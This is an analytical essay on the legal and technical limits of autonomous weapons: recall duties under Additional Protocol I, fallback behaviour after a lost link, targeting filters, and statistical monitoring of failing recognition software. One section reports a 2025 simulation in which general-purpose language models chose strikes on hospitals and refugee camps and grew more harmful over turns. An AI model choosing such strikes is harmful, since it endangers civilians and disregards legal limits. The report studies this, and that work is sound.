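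In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early design for enforcing legal rules. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. The governor blocks any proposed attack that violates a prohibition taken from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Even if no prohibition applies, the robot may fire only if its orders require it to. Another part of the governor looks for a weapon and an aim point that reduce civilian harm, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great. The design assumes that the robot has already identified its target correctly.

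In 2022, Kwik and colleagues modelled the whole cycle by which a commander chooses and attacks targets. They based their hypothetical system on American and NATO practice.

| Stage | What the commander does | Legal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal analysis | Works out what the operation should achieve | None yet, but the goals affect what counts as military advantage |
| Target analysis | Identifies possible targets | Is each one a military objective? Which of several similar targets endangers civilians least? |
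| Capability analysis | Compares weapons and ways of using them | Is the weapon lawful? Would the harm be excessive? Can another method reduce it? |
| Capability assignment | Matches weapons to targets and adds safeguards | Repeat the earlier checks in more detail, and warn civilians where possible |
| Execution | Carries out the attack | Cancel if an assumption proves false before the point of no return |
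| Assessment | Examines the results | Keep records, and deal with any violations |

The software version takes the commander's goals and intelligence about the situation as inputs. The system lists the attacks it could make, predicts the possible results of each and their probabilities, and rates those results for military advantage and incidental civilian harm. Each attack must then pass five filters, which cover weapons treaties, the commander's goals, harm reduction, proportionality and the choice of the least dangerous target. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

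An attack passes the proportionality filter if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. The paper doesn't say what p should be. The filter for reducing harm uses the same ratio and selects the attack for which it is lowest. This can give an odd result. Say that the commander's goal requires an advantage of at least 10. One attack offers exactly 10 with an expected harm of 2, for a ratio of 0.20. Another offers 20 with a harm of 3, for a ratio of 0.15. The filter selects the second attack, although the first achieves the goal and harms fewer people.

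A more serious difficulty is that the filters depend on information the system must already have. None of the five separately checks that the target is a military objective, so the system has to establish this beforehand. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult for real systems. The filters also need numbers for harm and advantage. To obtain them, people would score many example results, and software would learn from these to score new ones.

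Kwik and colleagues chose to keep the legal checks transparent but let opaque, learned software supply the estimates. An investigator could then see exactly which rule allowed an attack, but a wrong estimate can still let through an attack that the rule should block. Suppose the software expects a harm of 2 when the true figure is 6, the advantage is 10, and the limit p is 0.3. The attack passes because the estimated ratio of harm to advantage is 0.2, but it should have failed because the true ratio is 0.6. Kwik and colleagues say that engineers must therefore test the learned part statistically for each task, so the reliability of a limit enforced by software depends on the quality of those tests. The paper presents only a design, with no working system or trials.

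Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, address the different problem of whose authority a system acts under. They propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and attaching machine-readable legal terms that software checks every time the system acts. The proposal covers autonomous weapons, and they suggest that a mission plan could be written in this form. An expired permission could then block a strike automatically, and investigators could trace the permission to the officer who gave it. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a threat model and testing in practice among the open questions, and all three would matter a great deal in a war.

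### Can a language model keep the limits itself?

An army might prefer to rely on a model that has learned to behave lawfully instead of using the separate filters. This matters in practice because the American military has been buying large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to help plan operations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three general-purpose models choose targets.

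Each simulation began with an aerial crisis among six invented nations, all played by the same model. It ran for 14 turns, and in each turn a nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and railway stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

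| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The strikes on dual-use targets may have been lawful, depending on the circumstances, but those on a hospital or refugee camp, as the simulation defined them, were unlawful. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two models to make at least one civilian strike, but there were too few runs to tell whether GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 differed from each other. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

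The models also chose strikes that were more harmful to civilians as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. The mean number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A tester who stopped after four turns would have badly underestimated the later figure. An hour-long test is weak evidence for a commander who wants to use a model for a week of planning.

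These results are weak evidence of how a current military model would behave. Newer models have replaced all three, none of them had been adapted for military use, and Drinkall notes that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. Choosing badly from a list is also different from disobeying a commander's explicit limit. But the benchmark shows that an army can't assume a general-purpose model will avoid even obvious civilian targets.

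In the simulation, a software filter that deleted the five civilian options would have cut the civilian strikes to zero, whichever model was used. That is a good argument for enforcing limits outside the model. On a real battlefield, though, nobody labels the hospital for the software in advance, so the filter would depend on the same uncertain recognition as everything else. Even in the simulation, it would have left the bridges and railway stations on the list, and those need case-by-case judgement.

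### Incomplete tests, secret reviews and mercy

Critics object that no test can cover all the conditions of war. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to collect data on every aspect of a battlefield, where the terrain, population and civilian movements keep changing. They also say simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield.

If a munition makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, five types of target and three enemy countermeasures make 240 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 72,000 trials, and those trials wouldn't cover any new countermeasure the enemy introduced afterward.

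Limits based on testing work for conditions that somebody has thought of and a crew can recognise. An army need not test a munition in snow, for example, if it doesn't use it in snow. The limits fail when nobody recorded an important difference. If all the test vehicles happened to be clean, the report may not mention mud, and a crew that follows every condition will still be outside the tested range on the first wet day. Armies therefore have to combine testing with monitoring in the field.

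Another objection is that few states are known to conduct regular reviews, and those that do keep most of them secret. Whether states outside the Protocol have a duty to conduct them is also disputed. According to Bruun and colleagues, Article 36 is not recognised as customary law, though many states consider reviews good practice. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty has arguably become customary and binds all states.

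Secrecy also affects policy and research. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for British defence AI teams. Kwik and colleagues had difficulty checking their design against comparable military systems because they expected any such systems to be confidential.

One reply is that a condition can protect civilians without being public, as long as the crew knows it. Another is that a state could publish the conditions and keep the test data secret. An enemy would learn something from an announcement that a munition is approved only for places without civilian traffic, but far less than from its error rates. Neither reply helps much with a state that conducts no reviews, or whose reviewers approve whatever the generals want. Outsiders would have to take the evidence on trust, which is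 a weakness in a view that rests on evidence.

The last objection would apply even if the tests were perfect and public. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow IHL better than soldiers do. But IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. A soldier who finds an enemy cook asleep beside his truck may lawfully shoot him or leave him alone. They worry that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force as far as the law allows. They regard the freedom to refrain as essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

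In the design by Kwik and colleagues, the system ranks attacks by military advantage once they have passed the legal filters. No step allows it to spare someone it could legally kill.

A commander can answer part of this objection by setting limits stricter than the law, such as setting the munitions to ignore vehicles that are driving away from the front. This would spare some people, but the commander would be deciding about a category of vehicles before anyone had seen the people in them, and the limit would also spare a crew on its way to fetch more shells. Better test results would not weaken the objection, because no test can show when mercy is right: there is no correct answer to measure the weapon against. The objection matters little for a gun that shoots down missiles, which have nobody inside, but is much stronger against weapons that target people.

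## Must a weapon be recallable after launch?

A soldier can decide not to fire until he pulls the trigger, but the last chance to call off an autonomous munition may come hours before it strikes, unless someone can still communicate with it and stop it. Whether the law requires that ability depends mainly on the duty in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to suspend or cancel an attack. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an entry in its online casebook, describes the duty in one sentence and notes that the practical meaning of such obligations is often controversial.

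### The wording of Article 57(2)(b)

The provision begins "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that" and then lists the grounds for stopping, such as a civilian target or excessive civilian harm. It does not say who must stop the attack. The preceding part of the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but states argued over even that phrase when they negotiated the Protocol. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that Switzerland feared it would burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC sees some merit in this objection but says that most delegations wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where junior officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians.

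Quéguiner notes that the commentary applies the duty to cancel an attack primarily to the people who carry it out, but also to planners. An autonomous munition has no pilot to bear that primary duty. That leaves the operator, if there is one, the commander, and anyone at headquarters who hears that residents are leaving a town.

The provision also leaves open to whom the problem must become apparent. On a narrow reading, it must be someone who can still stop the attack, so a headquarters that hears of an evacuation after losing contact with its munition would have no duty to cancel. On a broader reading, it is enough that somebody in the attacking force knows, and the force must have arranged for the news to reach a person who can act. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, leans towards the broader reading. Under the manual, the person who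 launches a cyber attack may know nothing about its target, but anyone who learns that the target is protected must take appropriate steps.

Under the narrow answer alone, a force would benefit from not looking for new information. The ICRC closes that gap by requiring attackers to keep collecting it until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

Deciding whether to stop an attack is harder when the doubt is about proportionality than when the target is mistaken. If planners decide to destroy every bridge over a river, a pilot may think that destroying the one he is assigned isn't worth the civilian deaths, even though the operation as a whole is proportionate. Some commentators conclude that only the people who gave the orders should be criminally responsible for the result. Quéguiner disagrees and would have the pilot at least pause and ask, like the tank driver in his bridge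 example. An operator who watches one munition out of a dozen is in a similar position. She can't judge whether the whole operation is proportionate, but if the munition accepts a command to hold, she can delay it while someone else makes that judgment.

Article 57(2)(b) does not include the word "feasible", although the duties to verify targets and to choose suitable methods do. Taken literally, the treaty would require an attacker to cancel an attack even when the shell is already in the air, and no army could use artillery on those terms. Customary Rule 19 avoids this problem by requiring the parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC now describes the treaty duty in the same way.

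States outside the Protocol, such as Israel and the United States, are bound only by the customary rule. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a speaker from the Israeli military said in a personal capacity that there is some disagreement about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rule on precautions (IIHL, 2021). For recall, the difference between the treaty and customary rules is probably small, because a sensible reading of the treaty would not demand the impossible either. When feasibility is judged matters more, because stopping the munition may be impossible once the link is dead, but the commander may have been able to choose a different munition before launch.

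### When an attack begins and ends

The duty applies to "an attack", so it matters whether a munition that is still searching for a target is already attacking. The ICRC says the attack begins when the weapon is activated, mainly because people must make the legal assessments, and after activation the weapon can strike without any further human decision. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes.

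On this view, each engagement is a separate attack, but all of them begin at take-off. A weapon that strikes four vehicles in turn would have started four attacks, and each would presumably end with its strike. Oddly, nobody can say how many attacks are under way until the weapon has finished. This hardly matters in practice, because the commander has to judge every possible strike in advance anyway.

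On the alternative reading, an attack begins only when the weapon selects a target. This fits the Protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence" better, since a munition circling over an empty field has not yet done violence. But the duty to cancel would then have little practical effect. If the munition selects a tank and hits it ten seconds later, the attack lasts ten seconds, and news of civilians is unlikely to arrive in that time. The duty of constant care would still apply earlier in the flight, because it covers all military operations, but it sets no point at which a force must stop.

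One could also treat the whole flight as a single attack. The duty to cancel would then apply throughout, but the attacker might weigh the value of destroying a tank in the first half-hour against the deaths of a family in the second. The ICRC would allow such a comparison only where the strikes belong together.

### The comparison with an artillery shell

The best argument for non-recallable weapons is that armies have always used them. Jensen quotes the American defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote in 2015 that projectiles, from the first thrown rock, are by nature impossible to abort after launch. If a shell is lawful, a weapon cannot be unlawful merely because its crew can't call it back. The duty to cancel an attack would then bind people only while they can still act, so it would end when the munition left their control.

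This is true, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place its crew chose. A munition that searches for two hours gives the situation perhaps a hundred times as long to change, and it might strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres at any time during the search. Few gunners would want to fire a shell near a town with that much uncertainty about where and when it would land.

Jensen himself does not rely on the comparison. He accepts that some attacks cannot be recalled once a missile or cannon has fired, but he says that all autonomous weapon systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack. He treats this partly as a design requirement, which the legal review should test. A person need not be involved, because the weapon could stop in response to outside evidence or evidence it gathered itself. A munition that detected a crowd around a tank and broke off its attack would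 therefore apparently satisfy him, even without a communications link.

Whether that is enough depends on how one interprets IHL. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two approaches. In the first, IHL regulates only effects, so an army may divide the work between people and machines as it likes, provided the results are lawful. In the second, IHL also requires people to make the judgements. Jensen takes the first approach, citing Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help armies follow the law but should not be "an end in itself". The ICRC takes the second. The disagreement may matter more for later munitions than for today's, many of which cannot reliably recognise a crowd.

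Opponents of non-recallable weapons can object to the commander's choice of a weapon that nobody could stop, without claiming that anyone must do the impossible. In the ICRC's view, the duty to select means of attack that spare civilians may sometimes require choosing a munition that allows rapid intervention and deactivation over one that does not. An attacker also can't excuse a missing precaution by saying that it was impossible with the autonomous weapon, if another feasible weapon would have allowed it.

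By analogy with Quéguiner's view of precision weapons, a state would not have to buy recallable munitions, but it would have to use any it owns where practically possible. He quotes Michael Schmitt, a leading American scholar of the law of war, who argued in 2003 that excusing a well-equipped army from taking great care because its enemy is poorly equipped would run counter to the law's purposes. State practice is less clear. Australia's 1994 military manual left the choice between precision and conventional weapons to the commander, within the general principles of the law.

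This argument relies only on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which covers the choice of weapons and, unlike Article 57(2)(b), contains the word "feasible". Both sides can be right, since a commander may have done nothing wrong when the link failed but still have broken the law earlier by choosing the wrong munition.

There is still dispute over how much military disadvantage makes a recallable munition infeasible. Its radio signals may reveal where the crew is, and an enemy who breaks into the link could send a false recall. An army may have too few recallable munitions, such as twenty against two hundred tanks. An unreliable link also limits the benefit. If it works on half of all flights, it can prevent at most half of the mistakes an operator could stop with a reliable link, even if the operator acts every time.

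### One flight, minute by minute

Suppose the commander launches one armour-seeking munition to fly for two hours over farmland where enemy tanks are moving. An operator watches its video and can stop it. At minute 40, jamming cuts the link. At minute 50, a nearby town begins to evacuate, and headquarters hears about it by telephone. At minute 70, the munition finds a tank at a crossroads full of families. The tank is a lawful target, but the harm to the families would be excessive, and the munition can't reliably detect people.

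| Time | The duty binds only those able to act | The commander must prefer a recallable weapon where feasible | The weapon must have a capacity to stop (Jensen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Judge the whole flight, including foreseeable changes | Do the same, compare recallable weapons and plan for a lost link | Do the same, and confirm that reviewers tested the capacity |
| Minute 40 | Try to restore the link | Try to restore the link, and rely on the planned fallback | Only the munition's own sensors can now stop it |
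| Minute 50 | Use any other feasible way to stop it | Use any other feasible way to stop it | Use any other feasible way to stop it |
| Minute 70 | Lawful if the launch was reasonable | Possibly a breach that dates from the choice of weapon | Probably a breach that dates from approving or launching a munition that could not stop |

Before launch, the three positions differ less than they seem to. If the enemy jams links every day and towns near the front often empty out at short notice, both events are reasonably foreseeable. Under the ICRC's view of when an attack begins, the commander must then judge the strike at minute 70 as one that may happen with nobody watching. If the plan is acceptable only while an operator can intervene, it would not justify two hours in the air. The commander would have to choose a shorter flight or an emptier area, or make sure the munition stops attacking when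 it loses its link.

Losing the link at minute 40 removes a precaution, but it is not in itself a ground for cancelling, because it doesn't show that a target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. However, if the commander accepted the risk to civilians only because an operator could intervene, that judgement no longer holds.

At minute 50 there are grounds for cancelling the attack, and headquarters knows it. Doing "everything feasible" may then mean more than pressing a button that no longer works. The crew could try another frequency, send up an aircraft to relay the signal, or shoot the munition down, and somebody could warn the people on the road. The commander must also hold back the next munition. On the view that an attack begins at target selection, there is no attack to cancel yet, but the duty of constant care would call for much the same efforts.

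If the link had lasted until minute 55, the operator would have had five minutes to stop the munition after the news arrived, and would have been required to do so under every position in the table.

### What the munition does without a link

After minute 40, what happens at the crossroads depends mostly on the fallback behaviour that somebody set before take-off.

| Fallback behaviour | Result on this flight | Main risks |
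|---|---|---|
| Return | The munition leaves at minute 40 | It may get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation, and it carries a live warhead home over friendly troops |
| Self-destruct | The munition is gone at minute 40 | The blast or debris may hurt people below, and a two-second dropout could waste the munition |
| Loiter without striking | The munition circles and the tank survives | It runs out of fuel eventually and needs a second fallback |
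| Continue | The munition strikes at minute 70 | It acts on a human assessment that is at least 30 minutes old |

Loitering comes closest to suspending an attack, and self-destruction is a way of cancelling one. Quéguiner gives an example that favours waiting by default when there is doubt. An aircrew ordered to bomb what seems to be a command centre sees a protective emblem on it, such as a red cross. The crew must hold off, report what it saw and ask for confirmation. It may not bomb unless it receives further information showing that the target is military. A munition can wait like this more easily than a crew can. Jensen cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who points out that the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers give their lives to protect civilians, whereas an army can expose a machine to destruction.

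The main reason to let a munition continue is that stopping it considerably reduces its military value. If it stops attacking at minute 40, it loses 80 of its 120 minutes, and an enemy who knows this can protect its tanks with just a strong jammer.

Continuing is defensible only if the commander would have been justified, at minute 40, in launching a munition with no link for the remaining 80 minutes. That launch may well be justified against warships in an empty stretch of sea, but often would not be over farmland next to a town.

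One compromise is to let the munition keep attacking for a short time after it loses contact. A fifteen-minute limit would have stopped it at minute 55, well before it reached the crossroads, but a forty-minute limit would have let it strike the tank. The short limit works here partly by luck, because a timer cannot respond to an evacuation, and the munition might have reached the families at minute 52, when it was still allowed to attack.

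The munition could also combine these behaviours in sequence, circling for ten minutes without striking in case the link comes back, then flying to an empty field and blowing itself up. The wait avoids wasting the munition over a brief dropout, but the munition still has to find the field. Engineers would therefore need to test the whole sequence under jamming, including fake navigation signals, before a commander could rely on it.

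### What weapons in service allow

A person can stop most autonomous weapons now in service, at least in principle. According to the ICRC, this is true of warships' anti-missile guns and vehicles' active protection systems. The ICRC also warns that some weapons may select and strike targets too fast for anyone to intervene. An operator could then stop the weapon only between engagements.

Some loitering munitions rely on geographic limits instead of human supervision. An article that Jensen quotes describes the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area chosen by a person and attack enemy radars there. The article suggests that such limits on range may provide some control without human monitoring. This reasonably answers doubts about the target, because an enemy air-defence radar remains a military objective as long as it works.

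Limiting a munition to radar targets does less to resolve doubts about what stands next to the target. The NATO pilot who steered his weapon away from a church in 1999 was attacking a radar, and it was the right target. A munition that only follows radar signals would not detect the church, so a person would have to be watching to notice it.

In Ukraine, both armies jam drone links heavily. Some drones therefore use software that keeps following a target after the pilot locks on to it, so they can fly the last stretch without a signal. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Nobody can recall the drone during that last stretch, but it usually lasts seconds, so the comparison with a shell is fairly good. It is much less clear how often either army let drones choose their own targets after losing the link in 2025 and 2026.

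Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The pilot can keep watching and turn the drone away until just before impact. The cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, but within that range a commander will find it hard to argue that jamming made it infeasible to use a recallable weapon.

### What would settle the question

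States could settle much of the legal dispute by saying when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and whether "everything feasible" in Rule 19 also covers the earlier choice of weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac frame the underlying question as how far in advance people may make the evaluations that IHL requires. The group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could answer it in its further work, but what it has produced so far is compatible with both sides' positions. The December 2025 draft accepted timely deactivation, a self-destruction mechanism or both. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September 2026 that the references to control in the group's final report create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

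A clause that required a stop command wherever feasible, and a tested fallback everywhere else, would remove most of the ambiguity. States would still disagree about what is feasible, but that is partly a factual question, and armies could test how often links fail under realistic jamming, how often a recall command gets through, and how often the fallback works when the recall fails. If recall succeeded on 95 of 100 jammed test flights, a commander who had recallable munitions would need a very good reason to use other kinds near civilians. If it succeeded on only five, choosing recallable munitions would protect hardly anyone, and the commander would have to rely on shorter flights and emptier areas.

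## Can a decline in performance be noticed in time?

A commander can call off a munition or stop using a tool only after learning that something is wrong. In the two-hour flight above, headquarters learned of the evacuation by telephone, but it gets no such call when software begins to mistake hay trailers for tanks. More of the boxes on the operator's screen are wrong than the day before, but they look the same and appear around the same kinds of vehicle.

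A limit that lapses outside the tested conditions protects no one if the crew does not notice the change. The duty to suspend or cancel an attack has the same weakness because it applies only once a problem becomes apparent. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) count undetected failures among the main risks of AI weapons, partly because the models are opaque and partly because people trust their output too much.

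### How accuracy is lost

Recognition software learns which patterns in an image go with which vehicle, and some of those patterns have nothing to do with the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained software on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and it identified 91% correctly. A version given only the background, with the vehicle blacked out, still identified 63% correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained the software on images from two simple landscapes and tested it on images from three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 97% in the familiar landscapes and 23% in the new ones. A version given only the vehicle did a little better in the new landscapes, at 31%, so the background had been lowering the software's accuracy there.

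Gaps in the training images can be just as hard to notice. Shaya left some vehicles out of the training images taken at a steep angle, then tested the software on them from that angle. When the training images showed those vehicles only from angles 45 degrees or more away, the software identified 9% of them and mislabelled nearly all the rest as vehicles it had been trained on from the steep angle. It recognised the other vehicles fairly well, at 69%, so a user would have had little reason to distrust it.

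Accuracy varied similarly in footage from a real war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The sample was only 289 images, and no army had fielded this classifier. But a test on only the first and third videos would have missed the low accuracy in the second.

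Unfamiliar images are only one cause of decline.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Would the crew notice at once? |
|---|---|---|
| New terrain, weather or viewing angle | The software names the wrong object | Usually not |
| Camouflage | The software misses real targets | No, because a missed tank leaves nothing on the screen |
| Decoys | The software counts a dummy as a tank | No, unless somebody looks closely |
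| Jammed satellite navigation | The receiver loses its position | Usually, if the weapon can report it |
| Falsified satellite navigation | The receiver calculates a wrong position | Not without another source of position |
| Stale database | The weapon hits the right coordinates, but the building has a new use | No |
| Software update | The new version confuses vehicles that the old one told apart | They know about the update but not about its effect |
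| Lost link or computing service | New data or results stop arriving | Usually, unless the screen keeps showing old results |

The failures a crew notices immediately are mostly those in which something stops. If the system keeps producing its usual kind of output, nothing prompts anyone to check it. When the problem is an outdated database, there is no malfunction to find. For example, planners reportedly used outdated target data for the 2026 American strike on an Iranian school, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such cases for a person to check.

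Updates can weaken a system in some settings even when they fix a real problem in another. According to an explanation quoted by UAS Vision, Project Maven's video software needed refining in the first five days of a deployment because a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in earlier videos. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for one setting can weaken performance in others, including some that the original training covered. A unit that moves after a month could therefore find that its system works less well in the new location than it would have before the updates.

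### Checks on what goes in

The earliest warning would come from checking the images themselves, before anyone knows whether the software's answers are right. In a common method, the recognition software turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises what it has detected, and engineers store the lists for the training images. The check then measures the distance between each new image's list and the nearest stored list, and flags the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold so that only 1% of familiar images exceed it.

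Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this method for the US Navy and Air Force. They trained 50 versions of a network on simulated radar images of military vehicles, with added noise, and examined four of them closely. These are some of the results:

| Test images | Version | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly identified |
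|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | B | 92% | 91% |
| Real, from a similar angle | B | 30% | 80% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | A | 88% | 26% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | D | 96% | 81% |

In the first row, the check flagged nearly everything although the software was working well. In the last two, it flagged images at a similar rate for a version that was usually wrong and a version that was usually right (on only 114 images). Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot replace a measure of performance. The flags were still somewhat informative. On the real images from a similar angle, version B was correct on 85% of the images the check didn't flag and 69% of those it did.

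A commander who stopped every time this check flagged something would often stop for nothing, and crews would probably learn to ignore it.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared ready-made checks for unfamiliar images, using civilian aerial photographs. When models trained on one collection of photographs were tested on another, one model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Checks that judged each photograph separately barely distinguished the two collections, with false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%. Such checks would be little use to a crew, whichever way the rates are defined. On the definition in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), a check tuned to accept 95% of familiar images would also accept at least 83% of unfamiliar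 ones. Some researchers define the rates the other way round, in which case a check that caught 95% of unfamiliar images would wrongly flag at least 83% of familiar ones.

Checks that compared a whole batch with the training images did better, and they generally improved as the batch grew from 16 images to 64. One method was already reliable at 16. But if a drone finds one vehicle a minute, filling a batch of 64 images takes just over an hour, which is half the munition's flight. Almansour and Tonguz left this waiting time out of their measurements because it depends on the application.

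Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, also find existing checks poorly suited to images from aircraft and satellites, and propose one designed for them. Shaya suggests a much simpler check. The force always knows the angle from which it took an image, so the software should pass the case to an analyst if the nearest training image of a candidate vehicle comes from a very different angle. This catches only the gaps that somebody thought to record, but it does not require better software.

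### Confidence scores and second sensors

A confidence score is well calibrated if it reflects how often the software is right, so that nine out of ten matches with a score of 90% are correct. To calibrate the scores, engineers take matches that have been checked for accuracy, group them by score, compare each group's score with its share of correct matches, and adjust the scores where the two differ.

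The adjustment holds only for images like those used to make it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 American test of an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile from a slanting angle. The program then received data from a different sensor that was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%. Later programs may do better, but the test shows that a minimum confidence level can give little protection when conditions change. A sudden drop in the average confidence score is a useful warning, but a steady score is weak evidence that the program is still accurate.

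Comparing two different sensors avoids relying on the software's own estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a camera and a radar are each used to classify vehicles as military or not, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 18% of vehicles. If new camouflage reduces the camera's accuracy to 80%, disagreement rises to 26%. By the formula in the next part, noticing that rise reliably would take about 157 vehicles. That is a lot, but a computer can compare the results for every vehicle both sensors detect, and nobody has to establish whether each one was actually military. The comparison doesn't show which sensor has got worse, and it fails if the same decoy fools both.

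Checking one source of position data against another works well for navigation. Many guided weapons carry an inertial system, which tracks movement from inside the weapon and needs no satellite signal. If the satellite position suddenly moves several hundred metres from the inertial one, something is wrong. According to the American air force, the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, should typically land within 5 metres of its target with satellite signals and within 30 metres without them. In Ukraine, some missed by more than a kilometre. Kyiv Post explains that Russian forces could have drowned out the signals or sent false ones, and that Ukraine's older aircraft may not have passed good data to the bombs. Misses that large suggest more than a lost signal, because a bomb using only its inertial system should have landed much closer.

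### How many checks it takes

None of these methods measures how often the system is right. People have to find out whether each result in a random sample was correct to measure that.

Suppose a decision-support system nominates vehicles for attack, and 90% of its nominations are correct. Then the enemy changes its camouflage and the figure falls to 80%. The staff want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detects the fall 80% of the time if it has happened. The usual formula for a fixed sample gives

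n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detecting the fall. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. Among 69 verified nominations, the staff would expect about 7 errors if performance had not changed and 14 if it had fallen, with the dividing line at about 11.

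The statistician Abraham Wald developed a faster method during the Second World War. In his sequential test, the staff keep a score that starts at 1 and update it after every verified nomination. A wrong nomination is twice as likely after the fall as before (20% against 10%), so it doubles the score. A correct one is slightly less likely (80% against 90%), so it multiplies the score by 8/9. The staff raise the alarm when the score reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, which would take only four errors in a row from the start. They conclude that performance has not fallen when the score drops to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

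To find the average length of the test, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. An error then adds 0.693 and a correct nomination subtracts 0.118. After the fall, the average step is

0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044

The test ends at the upper line, 2.77, four times out of five and at the lower line, −1.56, once in five. The average end point is therefore 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 ≈ 1.91. Dividing this by the average step gives an average of about 43 steps.

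| | Fixed sample | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Verified nominations | 69 | 43 on average |
| Time at ten a day | 7 days | Between 4 and 5 days |
| All nominations in that time, if staff verify one in ten | 690 | 430 |
| Wrong nominations among them | 138 | 86 |

Half of those errors would have occurred anyway. The other half, 43 in the sequential test, result from noticing the decline late. Working faster does not reduce that number, because a headquarters that doubles both its nominations and its checks detects the decline in half the time but makes just as many mistakes before then. Checking a larger share of nominations does reduce it: if staff checked every second one, the extra errors before an alarm would fall from 43 to about 9.

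The size of the fall matters even more. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take a fixed sample of about 250, or 25 days, while the sequential test would detect a fall to 50% in about a day. Slow declines are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, although they also do less harm each day.

Real monitoring would be somewhat slower than these figures suggest. The sequential test wrongly gives the all-clear one time in five, and the staff then have to start again, which raises the average to about 54 nominations. Performance may also fall in the middle of a test, after a run of correct results has lowered the score. And if mistakes come in groups, as in the earlier convoy example, the staff may learn little more from ten verified vehicles than from one.

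The test also produces false alarms. If the staff restart it every time it ends, a system that is working perfectly will trigger one about every ten weeks. That is tolerable for one system, but a headquarters running ten systems would have a false alarm nearly every week.

### The truth about a target

Ten verified cases a day may be too high an estimate, because a struck vehicle may be behind enemy lines, hidden by cloud or burnt beyond recognition. The drone that could have observed it has usually moved on to the next target.

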